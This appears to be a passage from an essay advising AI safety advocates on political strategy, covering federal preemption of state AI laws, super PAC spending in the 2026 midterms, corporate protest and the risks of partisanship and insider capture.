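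Fiefia's position leaves room for such a bargain. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he opposed broad preemption at a panel on December 1 but said the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. States would keep authority over subjects such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. In the meantime, he plans to reintroduce his Utah bill in the coming session.

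Electoral work here should mostly reward supportive legislators. A Republican such as Celeste Maloy, who writes AI bills with Democrats, takes a risk that advocates can offset by providing volunteers and crediting her publicly. Attacking Republicans whose votes a bill needs would be self-defeating. If no large bill can pass, advocates might still get a clause giving the federal testing centre a legal basis and a larger budget into legislation that Congress has to pass anyway.

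### With a hostile government

Expertise achieves little when the people in charge oppose any rule. The White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that Fiefia's bill was "unfixable", so better drafting would probably not have saved it. Advocates can still keep a draft ready and pursue it in a more receptive state or country.

They can also defend existing laws. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* points out that a determined opponent can stop or weaken a federal bill far more easily than supporters can pass it. This advantage usually helps the industry, but it helped the states in July 2025, when the Senate removed the moratorium on their AI laws.

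To get new policy, advocates will probably need to put electoral pressure on the people who schedule votes. Where one party always wins, primaries are the most promising place to do this. Leading the Future also considered primaries more effective for making candidates known and shaping their approach to AI policy, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Fiefia's easy primary win suggests that Republican voters will not necessarily punish a candidate for defying the White House on AI policy.

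Money is the easiest kind of pressure to organise, but it has a poor record in contested races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races called by the morning after the midterms. Crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of them. They spent $74.7 million on losing campaigns and $28.3 million on winning ones. The Democratic wave explains much of this, but the results also show how little advertising can do against a strong national mood.

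Even a membership organisation that can turn out a few thousand voters in a committee chair's primary still needs a bill and an official willing to carry it. McCarthy (2014) found that electoral activity alone was not enough to raise Social Security pensions relative to earnings, and that existing political institutions shaped how much influence unions had.

Advocates can also pressure the companies. *A Neglected Mechanism of Social Movement Political Influence* (2014) uses five cases to argue that mass protest against corporations and other institutions with unelected leaders can change government policy. Protest can make these institutions less able or less willing to oppose a reform, so politicians face less pressure to reject it. A movement can begin without an ally in office, which makes the approach attractive in a hostile political context. But all five cases are successes, so they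 cannot show how often the approach fails.

In a similar case, Greg Brockman withdrew from Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected. No law changed as a result, and employees have more influence over a company than demonstrators do. But advocates who win over staff, customers or investors may weaken opposition to a bill before any official supports it.

### Objections to this advice

Electoral spending may turn catastrophic risk into a partisan issue, and there are already signs of this. Miller and colleagues describe Democrats who won by running against the AI industry, and report that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million in the 2026 elections, mainly to Republicans. If safety rules become a Democratic cause, it will be harder to find the Republican votes that a federal law needs. Movements also rarely have much influence on issues tied to a country's main political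 divisions.

Industry donations and the fight over data centres probably did more to cause this than safety groups did. American movements have often avoided the problem by supporting and opposing candidates in both parties based on their voting records or campaign promises. Public First tried this in 2026, but the Republicans it backed did badly. It is still too early to call the issue partisan. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the backlash that made AI super PACs change their tactics as bipartisan. But the risk that the issue will become partisan is real enough that advocates should sometimes support a Republican who is likely to lose, and should avoid races where their money would only help one party.

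Money can also discredit the champion it is meant to help. The charge that Alex Bores was one AI company's pawn was hard to answer because Anthropic was funding some of his support. But leaving champions undefended is risky too. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, said Leading the Future was trying to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI safety, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. That may work if every attack goes unanswered. Small donations from many people would be a better defence than late funding from a company with an interest in the law, and they would show that voters care.

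Advocates who spend their time with insiders may also learn to ask for less. Wiener's second bill dropped the power to stop a release, and British ministers have reason to go easy on the companies that give their institute access to models. Advocates who depend on good relations with officials are badly placed to criticise them. Amenta (2022) notes that the pension movement's influence over benefits did not always extend to the ideas behind old-age policy. A victory won through insiders may likewise leave the public unpersuaded, which may make the law easier for the next government to repeal.

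Pettinicchio's *Elites, Policy, and Social Movements* (2017) examines the claim that movements can work with policymakers and change public attitudes at the same time, and stresses how often people move between the two roles. It is still difficult for one organisation to do both. Amenta and colleagues cite research finding that protest against the Vietnam War had little influence because the movement could not threaten elites and persuade the public at once. They also report that the civil rights movement's political influence was associated with having many organisations that used different tactics.

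So the insiders and the critics should probably work for separate groups with separate funding. A group that negotiates should also decide beforehand which provisions a bill must keep to retain the group's support, and tell its members, so that they can judge the final deal.
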